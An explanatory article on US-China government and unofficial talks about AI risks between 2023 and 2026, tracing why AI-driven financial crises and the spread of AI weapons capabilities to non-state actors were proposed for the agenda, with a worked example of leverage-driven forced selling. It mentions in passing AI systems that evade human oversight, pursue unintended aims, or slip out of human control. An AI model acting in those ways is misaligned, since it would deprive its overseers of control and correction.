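# US-China talks on AI risks: why financial instability and weapons proliferation were proposed for the agenda in 2024 and 2025

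## The official talks of 2023 to 2025

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments have discussed its risks on and off since 2023. Officials held a first formal meeting on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. That November President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The official exchange then lapsed until 2026. In 2024 and 2025 former officials and researchers proposed topics that a fuller agenda might contain, including two dangers missing from both governments' published accounts of the early talks. One is a financial crisis that AI sets off or makes worse. The other is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it, and in particular the spread of AI tools to non-state actors, such as terrorist organisations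 or criminal gangs, that seek biological or cyber weapons.

Only government representatives can commit a government, so diplomats distinguish official talks, or Track 1, from unofficial talks, or Track 2, in which experts and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. The official talks on AI were private, and what the public knows of them comes mostly from readouts, in which each government publishes its own summary. Readouts are selective, so officials may well have discussed subjects that neither readout mentions. When both readouts mention a subject, both governments were willing to acknowledge publicly that they had discussed it.

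### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which says the two presidents agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of "advanced AI systems" and on making AI safer. That phrase is diplomatic wording for roughly what the industry calls frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

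The Chinese account has a different emphasis. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists AI alongside climate change as an area of common interest, and alongside counternarcotics and law enforcement as a field for cooperation. It says the two presidents agreed to "government talks on AI" but does not link the talks to any risk. It also says Xi told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were seriously hurting China's legitimate interests. The export controls at issue here are mainly legal limits on selling advanced US AI chips to China.

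Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, judged the Chinese text vaguer on AI than the American one. They considered the result modest because neither government had settled the form or subject of the talks. They advised putting mutual awareness and the exchange of good practice ahead of binding agreements, because each country's own regulations would affect how companies build models far more than any bilateral deal would. They also said it was unclear who would speak for China. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, had written the domestic rules on AI, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that autumn.

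### Geneva, May 2024

The talks took place six months later, on 14 May 2024. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had agreed in Beijing that April to hold them, according to *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt, 2024).

American officials briefed reporters beforehand and tried to keep expectations low. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) quotes one of them as saying, "We're not looking to develop a joint statement." The officials wanted to exchange views on technical risks and let each side state its concerns directly. They ruled out technical collaboration and joint work on frontier research, and said that American technology protection policies, including export controls, were not up for negotiation. They had also consulted allies in advance and described the dialogue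 to them as limited. One official said the United States was "in a competition to shape the rules of the road" with China, but also wanted to find out whether every country could accept some of the rules.

The chip controls were in dispute at the time. According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), the US government had revised its export rules several times in the preceding 18 months to cut China's imports of Nvidia chips. The restrictions also looked likely to extend beyond hardware, as Martina and Hunnicutt reported that the Biden administration was planning to keep countries such as China and Russia from obtaining American proprietary models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The developer of a proprietary model keeps its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, private, whereas anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model because its developer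 publishes them.

Neither government announced a detailed agenda. The American officials spoke of the risks of advanced AI, each country's domestic approach to them, principles of AI safety and the role of international governance. They mostly declined to answer reporters' questions about particular subjects. They would not say whether they would give priority to nuclear weapons, but they told Breaking Defense and other outlets that election interference was "not specifically on the agenda". The Chinese foreign ministry listed only the technological risks of AI, global governance, and other issues of concern to either side, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

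The delegations give a better idea of what each government thought the meeting was for. Two officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, came with them. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. With him, according to the Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in full, came representatives of five other bodies:

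- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state economic planner
- the Cyberspace Administration
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office

Both of the agencies that Huang and colleagues had seen competing for the lead therefore attended, under a diplomat responsible for relations with America. Neither list includes a finance ministry, central bank, financial regulator, health ministry, police agency or counterterrorism agency. If anyone in Geneva raised the use of AI in financial markets or by terrorists, they were speaking to people from institutions with other main responsibilities.

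The two governments published separate accounts the next day. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes a "candid and constructive" discussion of how each side manages AI risk, and says the United States raised concerns over "the misuse of AI", including by China. The Chinese delegation took what the translation in Geopolitechs calls a "stern stance" on US AI restrictions, and argued that the United Nations should lead global governance of the technology. Keaten and Chan (2024) observed in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. The two accounts share little beyond an exchange of views on risk and governance and a belief that AI brings benefits. The Chinese text adds that both parties recognised that AI also poses risks.

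The American phrase about misuse is the closest either Geneva readout comes to mentioning non-state actors. The word "including" implies that US officials had other culprits in mind besides the Chinese state, some of whom could have been criminals or terrorists. But Watson named only the Chinese government and, as Keaten and Chan reported, did not say what kind of misuse she meant or who else was behind it.

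Outside observers valued the meeting mainly as a precedent. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that the officials were mid-level and that neither country had expected a tangible outcome. It recommended human control over nuclear weapons as the next subject and warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

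### From a promised second round to the nuclear statement

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, went to China at the end of August 2024 for two days of meetings with Wang Yi. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) reports that they agreed to hold a second round of governmental talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House readout mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. Sullivan came closer to the Chinese version at his closing press conference, where he listed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" among the matters discussed, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). Both governments evidently meant to meet again, but they set no date. When a Chinese reporter asked what the administration still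 hoped to achieve before it left office in January, Sullivan named counternarcotics and contacts between the two militaries, but not AI.

The second round never took place. In September 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, still described the Geneva meeting as the last official AI dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another.

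An unofficial (Track 2) group on AI held its second meeting by video link on 7 August 2024. Wang Chao, president of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), chaired the Chinese side, which included a former ambassador to Washington. Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, chaired the American side. No finance ministry had taken part in the official talks three months earlier. Little can be inferred from Summers's presence, though, because the short notice that CPIFA (2024) published describes the discussion only as candid and in-depth.

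Biden and Xi produced the most concrete result of the period at their last meeting as heads of state, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they said that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) gives that wording, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) contains nearly the same sentence. The two governments had never said this together before. American diplomats had been pressing China and Russia to match a US commitment from 2022. When a reporter in Lima pointed out that China had declined only weeks earlier to sign a similar text at a conference in Seoul, Sullivan would not explain the change. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he answered, in the White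 House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

The Geneva meeting may have done little to prepare for the Lima sentence. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that the Geneva talks were not thought to have touched on nuclear decisions. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried about the long-term risk of two nuclear powers with strong AI industries failing to agree on anything in either field, and he presented the Lima sentence as a basic principle on which later talks could build. The sentence does not define human control or give either government a way to check on the other.

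The two readouts still differ. In the American text, the leaders also affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and they stress that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese text omits both points. Both texts include the need for more international cooperation on AI and the fact that each country had co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations. As at Woodside, the White House emphasized risk, while the foreign ministry emphasized cooperation. They published the same specific commitment only on nuclear weapons.

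### A year without official talks

Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward, and he had no assurance that it would. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post at the State Department survived the change of government in January 2025. It says this was mainly because the channel was staffed by generalist diplomats and NSC officials, with no institutions behind them that had technical expertise and authority over frontier models.

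Trade dominated the meeting between Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Trump (2025) opened his *Statement on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* with Chinese purchases of soybeans and sorghum. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) begins its list of Chinese commitments with fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and the treatment of American chip companies. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, Xi saw "good potential" for joint work on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases. He suggested that the relevant departments step up their dialogue, but no official AI talks followed that year. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July 2026 that talks planned for that September would be the first official AI dialogue under Trump.

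People outside government proposed ways to fill this gap. In October 2025, participants in an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy discussed AI, semiconductors and proposals for more communication between the two governments on digital matters (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). In *Busan's Unfinished Agenda*, Weitz wrote that the technology discussion in Busan had focused narrowly on chip export controls. He thought the presidents could usefully widen it to cover safeguards against AI-related crime and ways to limit the risks of AI-controlled weapons.

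### Which subjects came from governments

The readouts of 2023 and 2024 mention finance several times, but always separately from AI. After Woodside, the White House listed "financial" among the fields for working-level consultation, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs included finance among the channels the two countries had restored or created. After Lima, both governments praised their financial dialogue, and the Chinese ministry also reported an agreement to coordinate macroeconomic policy more closely. The readouts from Geneva and from Sullivan's August visit do not mention the financial system. The two governments therefore had one channel for financial stability and had opened another for AI, but nothing they published connects the two.

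The official readouts likewise do not link non-state actors to AI. The Woodside consultations were also to cover "arms control and nonproliferation", the long-standing diplomatic term for stopping the spread of weapons, again with no reference to AI. The governments were already cooperating against drug traffickers, one kind of non-state actor. The White House readout of the same summit describes joint efforts to keep precursor chemicals and pill presses from reaching cartels, which is a precedent of sorts for keeping dangerous materials away from criminals. No readout from these two years describes similar cooperation on AI models, biological weapons or criminal hackers. The Chinese account of Busan lists telecom fraud and money laundering in the same sentence as AI, but as separate items.

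The two governments therefore put forward few subjects. Both raised the risks of AI in general terms, their own ways of managing those risks, and international governance. The United States also raised Chinese misuse of AI and the need for prudence in military uses of AI, while China raised the role of the United Nations and objected to US restrictions. The United States first asked for human control of nuclear weapons, and both governments later committed to it. People outside government introduced AI-driven financial crises and the spread of AI tools to groups seeking biological or cyber weapons into the public discussion of the agenda. An official may have raised either subject privately in Geneva, where the American side had said it expected to discuss "the full range of risks", but neither government reported it.

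The official exchange resumed in May 2026, when Trump and Xi discussed AI during Trump's visit to China and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

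## Who proposed these subjects, and the argument for them

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser during the Geneva and Lima meetings, named both financial instability and weapons proliferation as dangers in an essay he wrote after leaving office. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) called for sustained talks between senior officials of the two countries, even while they competed for the lead in AI. Project Syndicate published the essay in 2025, and the Australian centre Asialink reprinted it in January 2026.

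He wrote that non-state actors such as terrorist organisations could use AI to paralyse critical infrastructure with cyberattacks, make new biological weapons that evade detection or treatment, destabilise governments with disinformation, or strike with lethal drones. He wrote only one sentence about finance, saying that as AI becomes central to the world's banks, "AI-powered trading could cause a market crash in the absence of adequate firewalling". He did not explain what the firewalls would be or who should build them. His other reasons for talks were that military AI could start or escalate a conflict by accident, and that a powerful future system might pursue aims its makers never intended. He had already warned of "the democratization of extremely powerful and lethal weapons", along with lost jobs and misinformation, in his last days in office, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*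 (2025).

Sullivan did not expect quick results. He wrote that the sentence on nuclear weapons agreed in Lima took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording elsewhere, so agreeing with Washington would set Beijing apart from Moscow. He valued unofficial talks but thought they could not replace official ones. He considered nuclear arms control an imperfect model for AI because algorithms are much harder to count than warheads.

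His case can be rebuilt as four premises:

1. An AI-driven market crash, or an attack by a non-state actor using AI, would harm both countries.
2. Neither government can prevent it alone.
3. The two governments can discuss it without giving away many military secrets.
4. Their rivalry does not remove the interest they share in preventing it.

If all four claims are true, official talks could do some good with acceptable downsides. Sullivan argues that the dangers threaten both countries and that intense competition makes diplomacy more necessary. Other writers make the claims about acting alone and about secrets.

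### How well the argument fits each danger

A biological attack could harm both countries because a contagious disease can cross borders no matter who releases it, and even opponents of an early agreement acknowledge this risk. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, doubts that China would keep any serious commitment on AI safety. But in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he grants that a non-state actor who used an AI model to develop a biological weapon could threaten both countries with catastrophe.

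Cyberattacks are more selective. A criminal gang can attack American hospitals and leave Chinese ones alone, and a rival government might not mind. But Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) points out that people can misuse a model anywhere, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and declined to release it publicly. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) thought China's leaders were probably very worried that someone could use such a model against their country, which supports Singer's argument.

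A market crash would spread less evenly. China restricts the movement of capital across its borders, which gives its banks some protection from a panic in New York, but the country has much less protection from a fall in foreign demand for its goods. American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue in October 2025 agreed that a full separation of the two economies would be "unbearable", according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). A crash severe enough to cause a recession in one country would therefore hurt the other through trade, while a brief plunge in share prices might not.

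The claim that neither government can prevent the harm alone is strongest for non-state actors. Developers use safeguards such as trained refusals and filters to stop their models from helping with harmful requests. But American safeguards do little against an attacker who can download an equally capable Chinese model and remove its protections. Singer therefore wants talks to focus on misuse that "neither government can contain alone".

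But much of the useful work is either domestic or global. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects the most important decisions to come from within each country. Singer notes that some measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be worldwide. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), an established foreign policy think tank in Beijing, gives a partial answer in a May 2026 essay, summarised in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. CICIR argues that only the United States and China have the capacity, resources and convening power to bring the rest of the world into an effective arrangement.

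Market crashes fit this premise poorly. Sullivan describes a crash that depends on a lack of firewalls, and exchanges and regulators can build most of those at home, for example by halting trading or limiting automated orders. If each country protected its own markets, diplomats would have little left to do except warn each other when a failure began to spread. London, Tokyo and the other large financial centres would also have a claim to take part. Deliberate attacks are a better reason to discuss finance bilaterally. Singer reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has warned of large-scale AI-assisted attacks on American banks. An attacker could use a model from either country, so this danger is part of the problem of non-state actors.

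*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes two ways unofficial talks could leak information. Participants might pass on knowledge of how to build more capable systems, or they might reveal how capable their country's systems already are. Sharing safety knowledge can also help others build more capable systems. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it easier to steer and so less likely to cause accidents, but also more useful to whoever owns it, including an army.

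Guest and Williams still found many topics with a low risk of either leak. Experts can compare how companies assess risks before releasing a model, how outside auditors check it, and how red teams, whose job is to make a model misbehave, work. They can also discuss routes to catastrophic misuse and ways to limit proliferation. But Guest and Williams recommend sharing the technical details only of tests for abilities that would help an AI system evade human oversight. Singer similarly advises governments not to explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, and not to share specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into models. Sheehan would judge each technique by its effects. If one made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

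Cyber risks are the hardest to discuss on these terms. Asia Society attributes this to Chinese operations against American infrastructure and longstanding American complaints about theft. The US government is also developing a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of frontier models under a June 2026 executive order, so American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts little about what they test for. Asia Society expects biological and nuclear risks to be easier to discuss, since neither government wants third parties to acquire such weapons. Financial supervisors have fewer military secrets to protect, and the two governments already had a financial dialogue in 2024, but supervisors would still have reason to keep quiet about weaknesses in their banks' defences.

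Supporters of talks often cite the Cold War as evidence that rivals can share an interest. MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, recalls that American and Soviet experts worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of data on missiles. McGuire objects that the Chinese government ranks this shared interest well below catching up with the United States, and will use talks for that purpose. Senator Richard Blumenthal, whom Semafor quoted in 2026, likewise doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected a channel for talks to involve theft of intellectual property.

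Sheehan replies that the talks do not need trust. Each government would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and officials would learn from the quality of the conversation whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a danger. Teng, a commentator quoted in the state newspaper China Daily in June 2026, made much the same point from the Chinese side: "Cooperation is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection." There is some evidence that Chinese priorities have changed. The Shanghai AI Lab has run its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's.

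McGuire's objection applies less to finance, because a rule on automated trading would not slow either country's development of frontier models. Finance is therefore the easier of the two subjects to discuss, but the two governments also have less need to discuss it.

### What other agendas included

Sullivan was unusual in proposing financial instability and weapons proliferation together. Several groups drew up agendas between 2024 and 2026, and the subjects they included depended a good deal on how they chose them.

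Some authors chose subjects based on what they thought the two governments could achieve. Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published a list in January 2024, which the Washington think tank CSIS translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They thought arms control was too sensitive and too hard to inspect for an early agreement, and saw more room for consensus on what Chinese writers call non-traditional security, meaning threats other than war between states. They suggested exchanging experience of domestic regulation, comparing ways to identify AI-generated video and text, and acting jointly against criminals and terrorists. They also wanted both countries to avoid misusing export controls, which American officials had no intention of negotiating.

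Webster and Hass made the opposite judgment about nuclear weapons that same month. In Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* (2024), they proposed human control of nuclear launches as an early success, and ten months later Biden and Xi agreed on it. They also proposed discussing labels for AI-generated content and standards for sharing data. They left out chip controls and Chinese domestic surveillance because they expected either topic to deadlock the talks.

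Other proposals came from unofficial talks. By early 2024 the Brookings Institution and a security studies centre at Tsinghua had been running a dialogue on AI in national security for five years. The participants had already reached a common understanding that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This showed that experts from both countries could accept the idea, though it does not prove that they influenced the presidents. Hass and Kahl described the dialogue in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) and drew on it to propose an official agenda. The agenda covered military AI, deepfakes, and AI that helps people release dangerous pathogens or attack hospitals, dams, water plants, power grids and air traffic control, but they did not mention banks or stock exchanges.

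The group that Craig Mundie and Larry Summers co-chair on the American side has published much less. It held its third meeting by video on 28 February 2025, after the change of government in Washington. The Chinese participants included a former deputy secretary-general of China's cabinet, a senior vice president of the internet company Baidu and several specialists in AI governance. The subject was "Current Risks in AI Governance and Proposed Recommendations", but CPIFA's notice of the meeting contains no recommendations. Like the notice of the second meeting, it does not show whether anyone raised finance.

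The participants in the October 2025 dialogue published their conclusions and described unofficial talks as often the only venue still working. They asked both governments to refrain from cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres and critical infrastructure, to make their methods of testing models compatible, and to set up a high-level dialogue on loss of human control. They also agreed that AI poses "systemic risks" that no country can address alone. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations document does not use the phrase in its financial sense, which is the risk that trouble at some firms or in some markets spreads until the financial system stops working. Although the head of a green finance association led the Chinese delegation, the AI recommendations do not mention financial stability. The participants came closest when they agreed that the returns on the huge investments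 in AI companies were still unclear.

Another group, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), chose its topics by looking for common ground in US and Chinese policy documents and setting aside topics that seemed too sensitive. Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative published their report, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, in January 2025. A conference paper from the same study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in detail.

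The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. The documents included laws, technical standards and company papers. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. They read the texts in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by risk and form of regulation. Two authors then independently graded how far the countries agreed on each topic. Strong overlap meant most of the material agreed, moderate overlap meant partial agreement with important differences, and weak overlap meant most of the evidence suggested different understandings.

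The two countries agreed most on product safety, meaning that AI systems should work reliably and users should have information about how they work. Their positions overlapped moderately on dangerous capabilities, including help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but classed it as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. American documents dealt more with uplift, which is how much better someone performs a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 text but removed the reference from a later draft.

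Siddiqui and colleagues nevertheless made dangerous capabilities and proliferation to non-state actors their first recommendation for official talks, although their grades alone would have put reliability first. They reasoned that both countries want to prevent the theft of model weights (a model's trained parameters), and that skilled hackers who work for no government are a common enemy. The evidence is also dated, because 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden executive order on AI that Trump later rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that a topic on which two countries agree is not necessarily the most valuable one to discuss. None of their eight categories of risk covers finance, so their method could not have revealed a shared concern about financial crises.

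Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China and six people involved in AI safety or unofficial dialogues for a September 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Each person gave twelve topics two scores from 1 to 5, one for the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress and one for the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from AI.

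Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful. They gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The safety specialists were more optimistic on almost every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
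- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel found a small sample of thirteen people through professional contacts and referrals, and the officials among them had all served the same government. The difference between the groups is still informative, because the people who had negotiated with China expected less from it.

Two other agendas appeared in 2026. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), wanted risks that experts could treat as technical problems. They chose offensive cyber capabilities, unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Xiao, of the Tsinghua centre, took her categories from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment, and considered misuse by non-state actors the most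 promising place to start. Her "systemic risks" are effects on children, jobs and education.

| Agenda | Basis for choosing | Biological | Cyber | Nuclear | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhu, 2024 | Likely consensus | No | No | Judged too hard | No |
| Webster and Hass, 2024 | Likely progress | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hass and Kahl, 2024 | Unofficial talks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
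| Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025 | Overlap between documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025 | Agreement between delegations | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sullivan, 2025 | Own judgment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CICIR, 2026 | Own judgment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026 | Technical problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xiao, 2026 | Categories of a scientific report | Yes | Yes | No | No |
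| Kimmel, 2026 (top four topics) | Poll | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Biological and nuclear dangers each appear in seven of these ten agendas, cyberattacks in six and finance in two. CICIR included finance only as one of several fields in which loss of control over AI could cause trouble. But the ten agendas are not independent. Kimmel took some of his topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, Hass co-wrote both Brookings papers, and Xiao's centre was the Chinese partner in the Brookings dialogue. Most of the writers work on security, technology or relations with China, and financial regulators have their own meetings. Finance's absence from the other eight agendas probably reflects who wrote them more than any considered view that AI poses little danger to markets.

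Official priorities in 2026 were similar. Bessent said the new dialogue was meant to make sure "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. As Treasury secretary, though, he was well placed to add finance to the agenda. Asia Society expected him to have an important role in managing the American side of the talks, especially where AI security affects financial stability.

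### How ambitious the talks should be

People who agreed on the subjects disagreed about what governments should seek from discussing them. McGuire had the most demanding aim, an agreement to limit both countries' AI capabilities, but he did not think it possible yet. Writing before the summit of May 2026, he put China eight months behind the United States and called an effective agreement "unattainable" as long as China believed it could catch up and did not fear punishment for cheating. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his hope for constraints on both countries but leave out this condition.

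McGuire therefore proposes tightening export controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months, while holding a narrow dialogue on safety. He argues that Chinese leaders would then have reason to fear American models and would accept limits on their own in exchange for modest limits on American ones. The plan depends on China responding to a wider gap by negotiating, but China might equally try harder to catch up or leave the talks. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports a related objection from Paul Triolo, an industry analyst at the consultancy DGA Group. Criticising an Anthropic policy memo, he argued that a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying will make technical talks on safety harder.

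The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, by contrast, considers the chip controls a failure and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact like the nuclear agreements of the Cold War, according to Domino Theory and The Wire China. Singer and Sheehan both reject such a trade. Sheehan argues that safety work takes sustained effort, and that a government would not make that effort if it had agreed to the work only as a concession.

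Triolo wants something between a treaty and a conversation. He thinks the dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments agree on red lines, meaning actions that both regard as unacceptable. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his list, which covers AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, theft of models and use by non-state actors. Red lines are less restrictive than McGuire's limits because each country can still build more capable models. But they are still promises, and R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that when cheating is hard to detect, a formal agreement constrains the party that complies and gives an advantage to the one that cheats.

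MacCarthy and Schonander think even red lines are too much for the next phase. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly and compare how they test models, what they find and how they reduce the risks. Neither side would bargain, and export controls, limits on open-weight models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. Red lines might follow once the meetings had restored minimal trust. Their proposal follows what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country acts for its own reasons and informs the other. It is the easiest of the three aims to begin and the least ambitious. Sheehan concedes that it may not be enough if the technology advances in certain ways, and McGuire expects that dialogue alone could build relationships but would not change Chinese priorities.

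MacCarthy and Schonander think the Lima sentence shows what such exchanges might produce. Each government already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons, so neither had to give anything up, and they negotiated only when and where to say so. Those negotiations still took more than a year, according to Sullivan.

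## How AI could start or worsen a financial crisis

In his only sentence on finance, Sullivan warned that AI-powered trading could crash a market. A crash does not always become a crisis, because share prices can fall a long way while banks keep lending and companies keep paying their staff. In finance, systemic risk covers only trouble that spreads through the whole system. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), European Union law defines it as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences" for the EU's internal market and the real economy.

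Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada expect AI to amplify the old causes of financial crises more than it adds new ones. Their 2024 paper, *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, lists three such causes: financial firms borrow too much, rush for safe assets when their survival is in doubt, and cannot see one another's positions well enough to trust each other under stress. When they wrote, AI had not yet caused a notable crisis, so most of the evidence comes from theory, simulations and the record of older, simpler trading programs.

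### Similar models and forced sales

Funds that use the same model, or different models built on the same data, tend to own the same assets and sell them at the same time. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI makes this more likely because a few technology companies and data vendors increasingly supply the models, data and computing power. Any bad news about the shared assets can then start a sell-off, and falling prices can force funds that borrowed money to sell more, pushing prices down further.

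Suppose a fund has assets of 100, financed by 90 of debt and 10 of its own equity. Its leverage L, the ratio of assets to equity, is 10. If the fund loses 1, its assets fall to 99 and its equity to 9, so its leverage rises to 11. If its lenders or its own rules limit leverage to 10, it can keep only 90 of assets, so it must sell 9 and use the money to repay debt. In general, a fund with original equity E that loses x has assets of LE − x but can keep only L(E − x), so it must sell the difference, which is (L − 1) times the loss.

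The sale pushes prices down. Let k be the further loss that each unit sold causes on everything such funds hold. Selling 9 causes a loss of 9k, which forces another sale, and so on. Each round of losses is k(L − 1) times the one before, and if that number is below 1, the total loss is 1/(1 − k(L − 1)) times the first loss.

| Losses | k = 0.05 | k = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial loss | 1.00 | 1.00 |
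| After first forced sale | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| After second | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| After third | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Total over all rounds | 1.8 | 10 |

If k is 0.10, the total loss equals the fund's entire equity. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real market. The formula is a first-order approximation because it holds k constant. In practice, a fund that has sold half its portfolio has fewer assets left that can lose value, while prices may fall faster as buyers run out.

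Shared models can raise k in two ways. First, a sale can cause losses at more funds. Suppose each unit sold lowers the price by 0.05 per cent. If one fund holds 100 units, k is 0.05. If a second fund follows the same model and also holds 100, the same sale causes losses on 200 units, and k for the pair is 0.10. The multiplier rises from 1.8 to 10, although neither fund has borrowed more. Second, investors who might have bought at the lower price will hold back if their models also give a sell signal, so each sale lowers the price further.

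The spiral stops when an investor or central bank with cash and no need to sell steps in. Lower leverage also weakens it. A fund with leverage of 5 would face a multiplier of only 1.7 even if k were 0.10.

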